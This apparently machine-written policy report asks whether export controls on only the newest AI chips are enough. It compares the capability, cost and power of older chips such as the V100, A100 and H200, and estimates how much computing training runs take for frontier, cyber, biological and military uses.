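# Older AI Chips and Whether Controlling Only the Newest Ones Is Enough

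## What counts as an older AI chip, and what it means for a control to suffice

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that artificial intelligence models need. Chatbots, image generators and most other well-known AI systems run on thousands of these chips at a time in data centres. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. About half were from the US company Nvidia. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, whoever designs them.

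This concentration makes the chips a convenient target for policy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have proposed schemes to register or monitor chips worldwide. Any such control must specify which chips it covers. A common choice is to cover only the newest, on the assumption that anything behind the frontier (the most capable models and machines of the day) no longer matters much.

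Two events in November 2026 make the question current. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia confirmed on 17 November that it no longer ships its licensed Hopper chips, which are two generations behind its leading family, to China. Two days later, a US rule took effect on data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to computing. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule's threshold is based on the combined performance of all the covered chips, not just the newest.

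### What the chips do in training and in inference

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer predicts the next piece of an example text, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over a vast body of text. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Inference is the use of the finished model, whose weights stay fixed while it produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

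A chip's arithmetic speed, measured in FLOP per second, usually matters most for training. Real workloads reach only part of the chip's theoretical speed, and engineers call that fraction utilisation.

Inference depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its own memory. To produce one token for one user, a chip running a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each must read all 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so this takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at roughly two operations per weight, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users in one batch, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them, but memory often remains the limit. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new type of inference chip, argues that reasoning models make the problem worse because their outputs are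 long. Arithmetic speed is usually the constraint in the first stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's question, because it can handle all the question's tokens together.

The remaining property is interconnect, the links that carry data between chips. The largest models do not fit on one chip, and a frontier training run uses many thousands of chips that must exchange results throughout. Slow links leave expensive processors idle. NVIDIA (2020) gives the speed of NVLink, its own connection between chips in a server, as 600 gigabytes per second for the A100, almost ten times the speed of the standard PCIe connector. The number of chips on the fast links also matters. NVLink joins eight chips in a typical Hopper server and 72 in the larger Blackwell systems.

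### Generations and number formats

The newest chips are the most capable generation on sale at a given date. In late 2026, these are Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin families and their equivalents from other designers. Older chips are data-centre AI chips at least one generation behind, such as the V100, the A100, and the Hopper family's H100 and H200.

The table below takes its V100 figures from NVIDIA's datasheet (NVIDIA 2019) and its A100 figures from NVIDIA's datasheet for the version with 80 gigabytes of memory. For the later chips, arithmetic speeds come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, and memory bandwidths come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Speeds are in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. The table gives only a date for Rubin.

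| Chip | Released | Speed at the stated format (TFLOP/s) | Rough 16-bit equivalent (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 (16-bit) | 125 | 0.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 (16-bit) | 312 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 990 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 2024 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 990 | 4.8 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 4,500 (8-bit); 9,000 (4-bit) | 2,250 | 8.0 |
| Rubin | 2026 | – | – | – |

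A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits increases rounding error but allows more operations per second. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision doubles the speed. Comparing the chips' headline figures directly therefore overstates progress. The B200's 9,000 is 72 times the V100's 125, but two halvings of precision account for a factor of four, so the gain at equal precision is about 18 times. The 16-bit column applies this rule to the later chips, so its figures for them are approximations.

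Datasheet speeds can also be misleading. NVIDIA lists two 16-bit speeds for the A100, 312 and 624 teraFLOP/s, and the higher one applies only to "sparse" calculations, in which the chip can skip numbers that are zero. IFP's figure for a server with eight A100s is 5 petaFLOP/s, or 625 teraFLOP/s per chip, so it appears to use the sparse speed, whereas its V100 figure matches the ordinary one. Comparing the two servers on those figures would overstate the A100's relative speed by a factor of two.

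US export rules try to put number formats on one scale using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits. The A100 has a TPP of about 5,000 and the H100 about 15,800. IFP objects that TPP counts a 4-bit operation as equivalent to half an 8-bit one, which is wrong for many AI workloads. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its TPP is 50% higher at 4 bits. That extra performance benefits only developers who can train or run a model at such low precision. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained at 4 bits, and most models still used 16-bit formats.

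Hopper chips cannot calculate in 4 bits, but in inference they can still get much of the benefit by storing a model's weights in 4 bits and doing the arithmetic in 8, which halves the traffic to memory. Nvidia has advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times better at inference than the H200. That figure compares Blackwell at 4 bits with the H200 at 8 bits, and IFP attributes a factor of two to that difference alone.

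### Four kinds of hardware behind the frontier

The phrase "non-frontier chips" lumps together hardware with quite different weaknesses, and a control that catches one sort may miss another.

Previous generations are chips that were once the best on sale. These older designs may still have been made in modern factories. TSMC makes Hopper chips and their successors, Blackwell chips, on the same 4-nanometre manufacturing process (smaller numbers indicate newer technology), while the older A100 is a 7-nanometre chip, as ALCF (2021), a US supercomputing centre, notes. Previous-generation chips can also remain at the frontier after a successor appears. In December 2025, by IFP's count, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in the world still ran mainly on Hopper chips.

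Reduced chips are versions that a company weakens to meet an export rule, sometimes in only one property. Nvidia's H800, for example, kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had a slower interconnect. The later H20 reaches 296 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, about 15% of the H100's figure, yet IFP rates it as highly competitive on price for some inference work. The B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that the US government declined to allow into China, would have offered about half the B300's performance at about half its price, so a buyer could have made up most of the difference by ordering twice as many.

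A chip can also have a new design but come from an older manufacturing process. The main example is China's Huawei, which export controls cut off from TSMC and which now builds its Ascend chips through a separate supply chain. IFP says the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, and that unreliable software widens the gap in practice. For policy, this hardware is distinct because Huawei keeps making it. Rules on the sale of American chips do not affect that production; the relevant controls are those on factory equipment and memory.

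Consumer graphics cards, the processors in gaming computers, are the hardest to classify. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips and are arguably better value. They would still exempt gaming cards from an international scheme, because they expect that anyone trying to amass enough for a large cluster would be conspicuous. They accept that malicious actors could use small numbers of cards to run or adapt existing models.

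### Relative and absolute aims

Whether a control suffices depends on its aim. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, distinguishes two aims that people often confuse: a relative aim, which is to keep a rival behind, and an absolute aim, which is to prevent the rival from gaining a given capability at all.

The same control can meet the relative standard and fail the absolute one. Suppose that in 2020 a control had frozen a country at the hardware OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 that year, which took about two weeks. Epoch AI calculates that xAI's later supercomputer Colossus could repeat that run in under two hours, making it more than 168 times as fast. The control has done very well by the relative standard, but the country can still train a GPT-3 every two weeks. If the danger lay in something a model of that class can do, the control failed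 by the absolute standard from the first day, regardless of how fast computers elsewhere became.

A control can also stop being sufficient as training methods improve, because a given level of capability then requires less computing, and a stock of chips that falls short today may be enough later. Hampton uses the reporting threshold in the October 2023 US executive order on AI as a proxy for a dangerous level, and thinks China may be able to reach the equivalent of that threshold within a few years through better algorithms, without advanced chips. Hampton does not show that a model at that level would be dangerous.

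Controlling only the newest chips does not necessarily serve the relative aim of preserving the American lead. IFP estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing from chips produced in 2026 as China would. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would cut that to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, even with Blackwell still off limits. These forecasts rest on assumptions about Chinese demand, but the advantage would shrink because chips can be combined in clusters, so a large number of older chips can stand in for a smaller number of new ones.

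### The case for controlling only the newest chips, and the case against

The case for controlling only the newest chips starts from how fast the leading AI supercomputers improve. Their performance has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model known to have been trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation at the time. For the five chip designs from the V100 onward, the median was 3.9 years, and the times ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. At 2.5 times a year, the leading machine's performance grows about 36-fold in 3.9 years. The sample is small, and models are published some weeks or months after training ends. IFP expects future lifespans to be shorter because Nvidia now releases a new generation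 roughly every year.

Training for longer is a poor substitute for using faster chips. Epoch AI gives economic reasons to expect that training runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, since a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake one who started earlier. This argument is weaker when controls keep a developer from getting better chips, though the developer could still benefit from waiting for better methods.

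Aarne and Petrie give the most developed argument that governing the moving frontier is enough. They write about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are proposed devices attached to AI chips that would let an owner prove how the chips have been used, or would enforce rules on their use. They grant that any fixed capability becomes cheaper to reach, but argue that the same improvements also help whoever has the most computing power. The best-equipped developers therefore stay ahead, and can use their stronger models to build countermeasures against what weaker models can do.

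A dangerous capability, however, does not become safe because a better model exists. Hampton points out that small, specialised models may already pose serious risks, including help with biological or chemical weapons. Anyone who has such a model still has it after the frontier advances. Older chips also remain useful after frontier training moves to newer ones. When Epoch AI widened its analysis from the largest models to all notable ones, the longest-serving design was still in use for training 6.5 years after release. Part of an old chip's value erodes more slowly for inference, because memory bandwidth rose only about ninefold between the V100 and the B200, while arithmetic speed at equal precision rose about 18-fold. However, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that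 newer systems have advantages in inference that neither arithmetic speed nor memory bandwidth captures alone.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether defences will work. If the best-equipped actors have effective countermeasures in time, a fixed capability in the wrong hands becomes much less dangerous, and controlling only the newest chips may be enough. If countermeasures fail or come too late for some harms, the age of the chip is irrelevant to those harms. Aarne and Petrie's confidence about small, unmonitored stocks of hardware also depends on malicious actors being unable to get the weights of powerful models, but developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Even Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing stocks, with a comparatively low threshold for registration, so that inspectors could extend oversight to older data-centre chips if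 they proved more dangerous than expected.

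## Deciding which dangers the control must prevent and how much computing they take

Chip controls work by denying computing power, so judging one requires an estimate of how much computing the dangerous capability takes. That amount varies enormously. Grok 4, a general-purpose model that xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A basic image-recognition network, the general kind that lets a drone identify a vehicle, takes around 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth as much. A rule that makes training a model like Grok 4 slow and expensive does nothing to prevent someone from training a network that small.

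### Training runs on one scale

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per weight per token of training text. Two are the multiplication and addition that use the weight in a prediction. The other four belong to the backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust the weight. If a model uses only some of its weights on each token, only those weights count. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights used for each token, so the run took 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

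Many developers do not publish those two numbers. Researchers then estimate training compute from the hardware and the length of the run, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI's GPT-4, or by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known. Estimates from benchmark scores are rough, and were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested them on models with known figures.

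| Model or legal threshold | Training computation (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *US order of 2023, biological models* | 10²³ | Legal threshold |
| ESM3 (proteins, 2024) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Developer's figure |
| Evo 2 (DNA, 2025) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Weights and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Weights and tokens |
| *EU AI Act, general-purpose models* | 10²⁵ | Legal threshold |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's estimate from hardware and duration |
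| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Weights and tokens |
| *US order of 2023, other models* | 10²⁶ | Legal threshold |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |

No public estimate of training computation exists for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Estimating from benchmark scores has become harder because reasoning models use much of their computation at inference, so a high score no longer indicates a large training run. Epoch AI finds that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Sixteen months of growth at that rate after Grok 4 would give roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but nobody outside the companies can check that extrapolation.

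### The thresholds in the 2023 US order

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the government on models above a certain size but banned nothing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that the order had one threshold for models, at 10²⁶ FLOP of training, and another for data centres, at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. It lowered the first threshold to 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences (the order of the letters in DNA, or of the building blocks in a protein). President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office in January 2025.

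The order does not explain how it arrived at any of these numbers, so the reasons for them can only be inferred. The general threshold was set above existing models. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have exceeded 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, after the order was revoked. The same threshold would have exempted all biological models, since Epoch AI looked for one above even 10²⁵ in 2025 and found none.

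A more substantive reason for a threshold a thousand times lower is that all the computing used to train a model on biological sequences goes to the subject that could do harm, whereas a general model's training is spread over everything from poetry to programming. According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, 10²³ FLOP is roughly the scale of GPT-3. That much computing produces a weak chatbot by current standards, but in 2023 it could produce a protein model close to the most capable in its field.

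The threshold for data centres applied regardless of the chips' age. At 16-bit precision, about 101,000 H100s or about 320,000 A100s reach 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Either cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month at 40% utilisation. A rule based on total capacity therefore covers a large stock of older chips that a rule limited to the newest ones misses.

Caputo objects to all such thresholds because they measure only training compute, while developers increasingly make models more capable by letting them reason for longer at inference. Two models on the same row of the table may therefore have quite different abilities, so a training figure is best read as a rough guide to danger.

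### Frontier models and automated AI research

The most capable general models could assist with many kinds of harm. A related fear is that AI systems will take over AI research and speed up the development of their successors.

The final training run is only part of the computing that such work takes. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final runs with total spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments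 leave chips idle more often.

A follower can also spend far less than a leader on this computing. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. Denain and Wu assume that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. At that price, MiniMax could rent between 5,000 and 11,000 chips around the clock for a year, and OpenAI could rent between 190,000 and 380,000. A follower can skip some experiments by learning what worked for the leader, though Denain and Wu caution that three companies are too few to confirm the pattern. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average.

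Nobody knows how much computing fully automated AI research would need. It would add a heavy demand for inference, since many copies of a model would have to work at once. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports an early sign of that demand in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was already using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025 for research, training and customers together.

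A control on the newest chips is better suited to this danger than to any other, because the amount of computing needed to stay in front keeps rising. It still leaves a gap, because a developer with enough chips from the older Hopper generation could repeat the largest training run on public record. That run produced xAI's Grok 4 and used the Colossus supercomputer, which at the time consisted mostly of Hopper chips.

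### Cyber agents

A cyber agent is a model that finds and exploits weaknesses in software over many steps, without a person directing each one. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in this ability that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing. The amount of computation used to train them is not public.

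Open-weight models are a better guide to what other people can obtain. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. On short tasks it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in a long series of steps, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag behind closed models was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten in AISI's earlier internal tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but rates it significantly below the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

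There is also no public figure for how much computing it took to train GLM-5.2, but Z.ai's accounts show roughly how much the company spends on computing. According to Denain and Wu, it spent $216 million on computing for research and development in the year to mid-2025, enough to rent 8,000 to 16,000 chips for a year at the prices they use. It has probably spent more since.

An attacker who downloads the weights pays none of that cost and needs only the hardware to run them. A control on the newest chips can lengthen the lag between closed and open models, which gives defenders more time to repair their software, but it cannot restrict a model once it is published. It is uncertain how much harm will follow. Polls by Epoch AI and the research firm Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Such polls would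 miss a rare attack on a power grid or a government network.

### Biological design models

Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and can propose new ones. Researchers use them to look for medicines and enzymes, but the worry is that someone could use one to make a toxin or pathogen more dangerous.

These models are small by the standards of language models. The US company EvolutionaryScale reported using about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its protein model ESM3. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, trained the larger version of Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. That version has 40 billion weights, so the rule of six operations per weight per letter gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both models used at least ten times the threshold in the 2023 order, but less computing than DeepSeek-V3.

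Older chips can supply these amounts of computing. At 40% utilisation, a hundred A100s would complete a run of 10²³ FLOP in about three months, and a thousand would repeat Evo 2's training run in about seven. A laboratory or a medium-sized company could own or rent such a cluster. Hampton's warning about small, specialised models applies especially here, because a control on the newest chips does not limit training at this scale.

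A thousand A100s are not enough to produce a biological weapon, because a designed sequence still has to be made and tested in a laboratory. Nobody has shown that danger begins at 10²³ FLOP or at any other figure. A model's training data also affects what it learns. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, a precaution that works whatever chips a developer uses.

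General models can also explain methods and help plan experiments. Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. An assessor mainly worried about biological advice from a general model should use the frontier and open-weight figures above, since the 10²³ threshold applies to design models.

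### Computers inside weapons

A drone or missile has to carry its computer, which limits the computer's size, heat and price. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian attack drone, the V2U, and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin. Jetson modules are small computers for robots, far weaker than data-centre chips. The V2U probably navigates by comparing what its camera sees with stored images of the terrain, which helps when Ukrainian jamming blocks satellite signals. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* puts the module's price at $249.

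In August 2026 the Ukrainian service also announced that it had found a Jetson in a new Russian missile, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). Russia's Geran drones have reportedly carried the Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists, since 2023, as UNITED24 Media's *British Raspberry Pi Found Powering Russia’s Geran Strike Drone Despite Sanctions* describes. Ukrainian intelligence has an interest in tighter sanctions, but it has backed its claims with physical evidence. For example, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* gives the markings on the recovered chip.

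Training the software for such a weapon can also take little computing. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network from 2015, indicates the order of magnitude. It performs about 8 billion operations to process an image, and about three times as many when training on one. Training it with ninety passes through 1.28 million images therefore takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single A100 can complete within a day. A military developer might use a thousand times as much computing, which would still be only 3% of the 10²³ threshold.

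### What the Chinese military has asked for

The best public evidence on larger military systems comes from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), which advertises much of its purchasing. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List*. The PLA wanted AI to merge data from many sensors, improve the sensors themselves, and support decisions, including which targets to choose.

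Some requests name the chips. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. It wanted to run two Chinese open-weight models, with 70 billion and 32 billion weights, for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. A July 2025 request was for a server with reduced-performance H20s. A July 2024 request sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose operator could supply A100s or V100s, a model then seven years old.

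The largest count comes from WireScreen, a US company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its analysts reviewed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, and over 540 of them named a specific chip. According to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the A100 appeared in 177 records, its reduced version the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The A100 led partly because it had been on sale the longest, but buyers kept requesting it after its successor appeared.

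WireScreen's title overstates its evidence. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records do not show whether controlled chips reached the military. The records are still firm evidence of demand and of suppliers' promises.

Universities with military ties have bought or rented chips in similarly small numbers. C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted at least 56 restricted American-designed chips in Chinese university and institute contracts between July 2025 and January 2026 in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s in October 2026. Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, adds that the university had rented servers with eight H200s each to adapt existing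 models and sought computing services with at least 24 A100s.

### Whether military AI needs only a few old chips

The claim that a few old chips are enough is well supported for weapons and for most of the systems in these records. The buyers request one chip, one server or a few dozen chips, and they mostly want to run or adapt a model that a civilian company has already trained. Surveillance needs more hardware in total, because the work grows with the number of cameras and intercepted messages. But a computer can process each video feed separately, so an operator can spread the work over many ordinary chips without fast links between them.

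The opposing case is that planning, simulation and intelligence analysis need much more computing. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that some units in WireScreen's records simulate nuclear explosions and some plan war games. The largest contract WireScreen found, for about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that a US congressional commission concluded in November 2026 that the PLA was still seeking advanced Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons because Chinese processors lag behind.

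This evidence shows demand for more chips, but not that the work requires the newest ones. Even with eight chips in every server, the 474-server cluster would hold fewer than 4,000. Simulations of explosions and airflow usually need 64-bit arithmetic, and chip designers have sacrificed speed at 64 bits for speed at low precision. The B300 is much slower at 64 bits than the H100. The PLA has also shown that it can make do with less. John Costello of WireScreen told the Times that some of its tenders failed after the controls of 2022 and 2023, and that it took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements. Open tenders would not reveal a secret programme with much larger needs.

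Nvidia draws a different conclusion from the small orders. Its spokesman told the Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, that the PLA's requests fall far short of this, and that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. The 100,000 figure is reasonable for training a frontier model, but it has little relevance to a laboratory that wants sixteen chips to run a model that is already trained.

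McFaul and Bresnick describe how large numbers of advanced chips do matter to the PLA. China's best models come from civilian companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the PLA adopts them. One unit requested a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and another requested a cyber training range with DeepSeek models. If a control slows these companies, the PLA's next model will be weaker than it would have been, but the PLA will keep the models it already has.

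This weakens the American government's case for selling China the H200. Under this policy, which Wang and Delach call "strategic obsolescence" in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the United States sells chips that are obsolete but still powerful and keeps the best for itself. The policy may preserve an American lead in frontier models, but an H200 is already more powerful than most of the military uses on record require.

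| Danger | Computing needed | Does a control on the newest chips reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier general models | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest known run, probably more in 2026; experiments cost several times as much as the final run | Partly. It raises cost and delay, but large clusters of Hopper chips can still do a run of that size |
| Automated AI research | Unknown; a frontier model, many experiments and heavy inference | Partly, and more than for any other danger |
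| Cyber agents | Unknown for the 2026 models; no training at all for someone who downloads open weights | Only by lengthening a lag of about four to seven months |
| Biological design models | About 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| Drones and target recognition | Perhaps 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP to train; one small embedded computer to run | No |
| Surveillance and intelligence analysis | From one server to a few dozen chips in known requests; more as the volume of data grows | Hardly, except by slowing the civilian companies that supply the models |
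| Military simulation and large-scale planning | Up to a few thousand chips in known contracts; secret programmes may use more | Little, since older chips can do much of the work |

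## Counting the older chips and working out cost, power and time

A developer without the newest chips can try to compensate by using more old ones. How far this works depends on how many chips are needed, how much they cost, how much power they use, how long the run takes, and how many old chips still work. The number of chips needed can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

### From total computation to chip-years

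The computation that a cluster completes in a training run is

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

GPT-4's training run used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An A100 has a peak 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation it completes about 125 trillion per second, or about 3.9 × 10²¹ in a year. A run of GPT-4's size would therefore take about 5,300 A100-years, where an A100-year is the work of one A100 for a year or of twelve for a month.

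The table repeats the calculation for other chips, and for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's. The figures for the B300, a Blackwell chip, assume that its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed.

| Chip | FLOP in one chip-year | Chip-years for 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Chip-years for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 13,300 | 317,000 |
| A100 | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 5,300 | 127,000 |
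| H200 | 1.2 × 10²² | 1,700 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 2.8 × 10²² | 740 | 17,600 |

xAI's Colossus provides a rough check on the method. In June 2025, according to IFP, it had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell chips. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed, so the 200,000 Hopper chips alone could have supplied 40,000 chip-years in about 73 days, which is a plausible length for a run of Grok 4's size.

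To finish the GPT-4-sized run in ninety days, a developer would need about 21,600 A100s or 54,000 V100s. Those are large clusters, but companies have built larger ones. The Grok 4-sized run would take about 515,000 A100s or 1.3 million V100s in the same time. Older chips are impractical at that size unless the developer can accept a much longer run.

Halving utilisation from 40% to 20% would double every chip-year figure in the table. Assuming 40% for every chip probably overstates how well the V100 and A100 perform, because a cluster of slower chips needs more of them, and they must all exchange results. The figures assume 16-bit training, which is fair because most models still used 16-bit formats in 2025. A developer who trained at 8 bits would need only half as many H200s or B300s, but the V100 and A100 have no 8-bit format suited to training.

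### What a cluster of older chips costs

Older chips are cheaper to buy or rent, which partly offsets their lower speed. To find out how much, IFP compares the cost of whole clusters with equal total speed, using a cluster of B300s as the reference. Based on data from 41 clusters that trained frontier models, it assumes that servers make up 71% of the reference cluster's cost, the network between servers 19% and energy 10%.

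By IFP's figures, a server with eight B300s reaches 36 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits and one with eight H200s reaches 16, so it takes 2.25 H200 servers to match one B300 server. Suppose the B300 cluster costs 100 units in total.

- Servers: the H200 server rents for $22.58 an hour and the B300 server for $41.24. IFP assumes that purchase prices differ in the same proportion. The cost is 71 × 2.25 × 22.58 ÷ 41.24, or about 87.
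- Networking: IFP assumes that connecting a chip costs the same whatever its speed. The cost is 19 × 2.25, or about 43.
- Energy: the H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and the B300 server up to 15.1. The cost is 10 × 2.25 × 10.2 ÷ 15.1, or about 15.

The total is 145. IFP puts the premium at around 50%, and its method also allows for the extra layers of switches that a network needs as it grows. The calculation also comes close to another IFP result. If the B300 could train at 4 bits, an H200 cluster of equal speed would cost 4.4 times as much, which works out to about 23% of the B300's performance per dollar. IFP's figure for that case is about 20%.

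IFP also lists prices, speeds and power for A100 and V100 servers. The A100 and V100 rows below are calculated from those figures and are not IFP's published estimates. The comparison uses 16-bit speeds for all the chips, which for a B300 server is 18 petaFLOP/s. For the A100 server, it uses 2.5 petaFLOP/s instead of IFP's 5, which appears to be the speed for sparse calculations.

| Cluster of equal 16-bit speed | Servers per B300 server | Server cost | Network cost | Energy cost | Total | Total if the network cost stays at 19 |
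|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 1 | 71 | 19 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| H200 | 2.25 | 87 | 43 | 15 | 145 | 122 |
| A100 | 7.2 | 136 | 137 | 31 | 304 | 186 |
| V100 | 18 | 117 | 342 | 42 | 500 | 177 |

On these figures an A100 cluster costs about three times as much as a B300 cluster, and a V100 cluster about five times as much. If the owner of the B300s can train at 8 bits, both ratios double, to about six and ten.

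Most of the V100's cost disadvantage comes from IFP's assumption that connecting a V100 costs as much as connecting a B300, which is 18 times as fast. Under this assumption, networking accounts for more than two-thirds of the V100 cluster's cost. This is reasonable if the builder buys modern switches and cables for every chip, but a slower chip also produces results more slowly, so a cheaper, slower link might be enough. The last column shows the opposite extreme, in which the whole network costs the same for any cluster of a given total speed. The V100's premium then falls from 400% to 77%, and the V100 cluster becomes slightly cheaper than the A100 cluster. The true cost is probably between these extremes, so any single figure for the V100 is doubtful.

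The assumption about prices is better supported. In Epoch AI's sales data, an A100 costs about $12,000, an H100 or H200 about $25,000 and a B300 about $43,000. The A100's purchase price is therefore 28% of the B300's, while an A100 server rents for 27% of the price of a B300 server. For the H200, the figures are 58% and 55%. We can't check the V100 this way because Epoch AI's data begins in 2022, when Nvidia's main product was already the A100.

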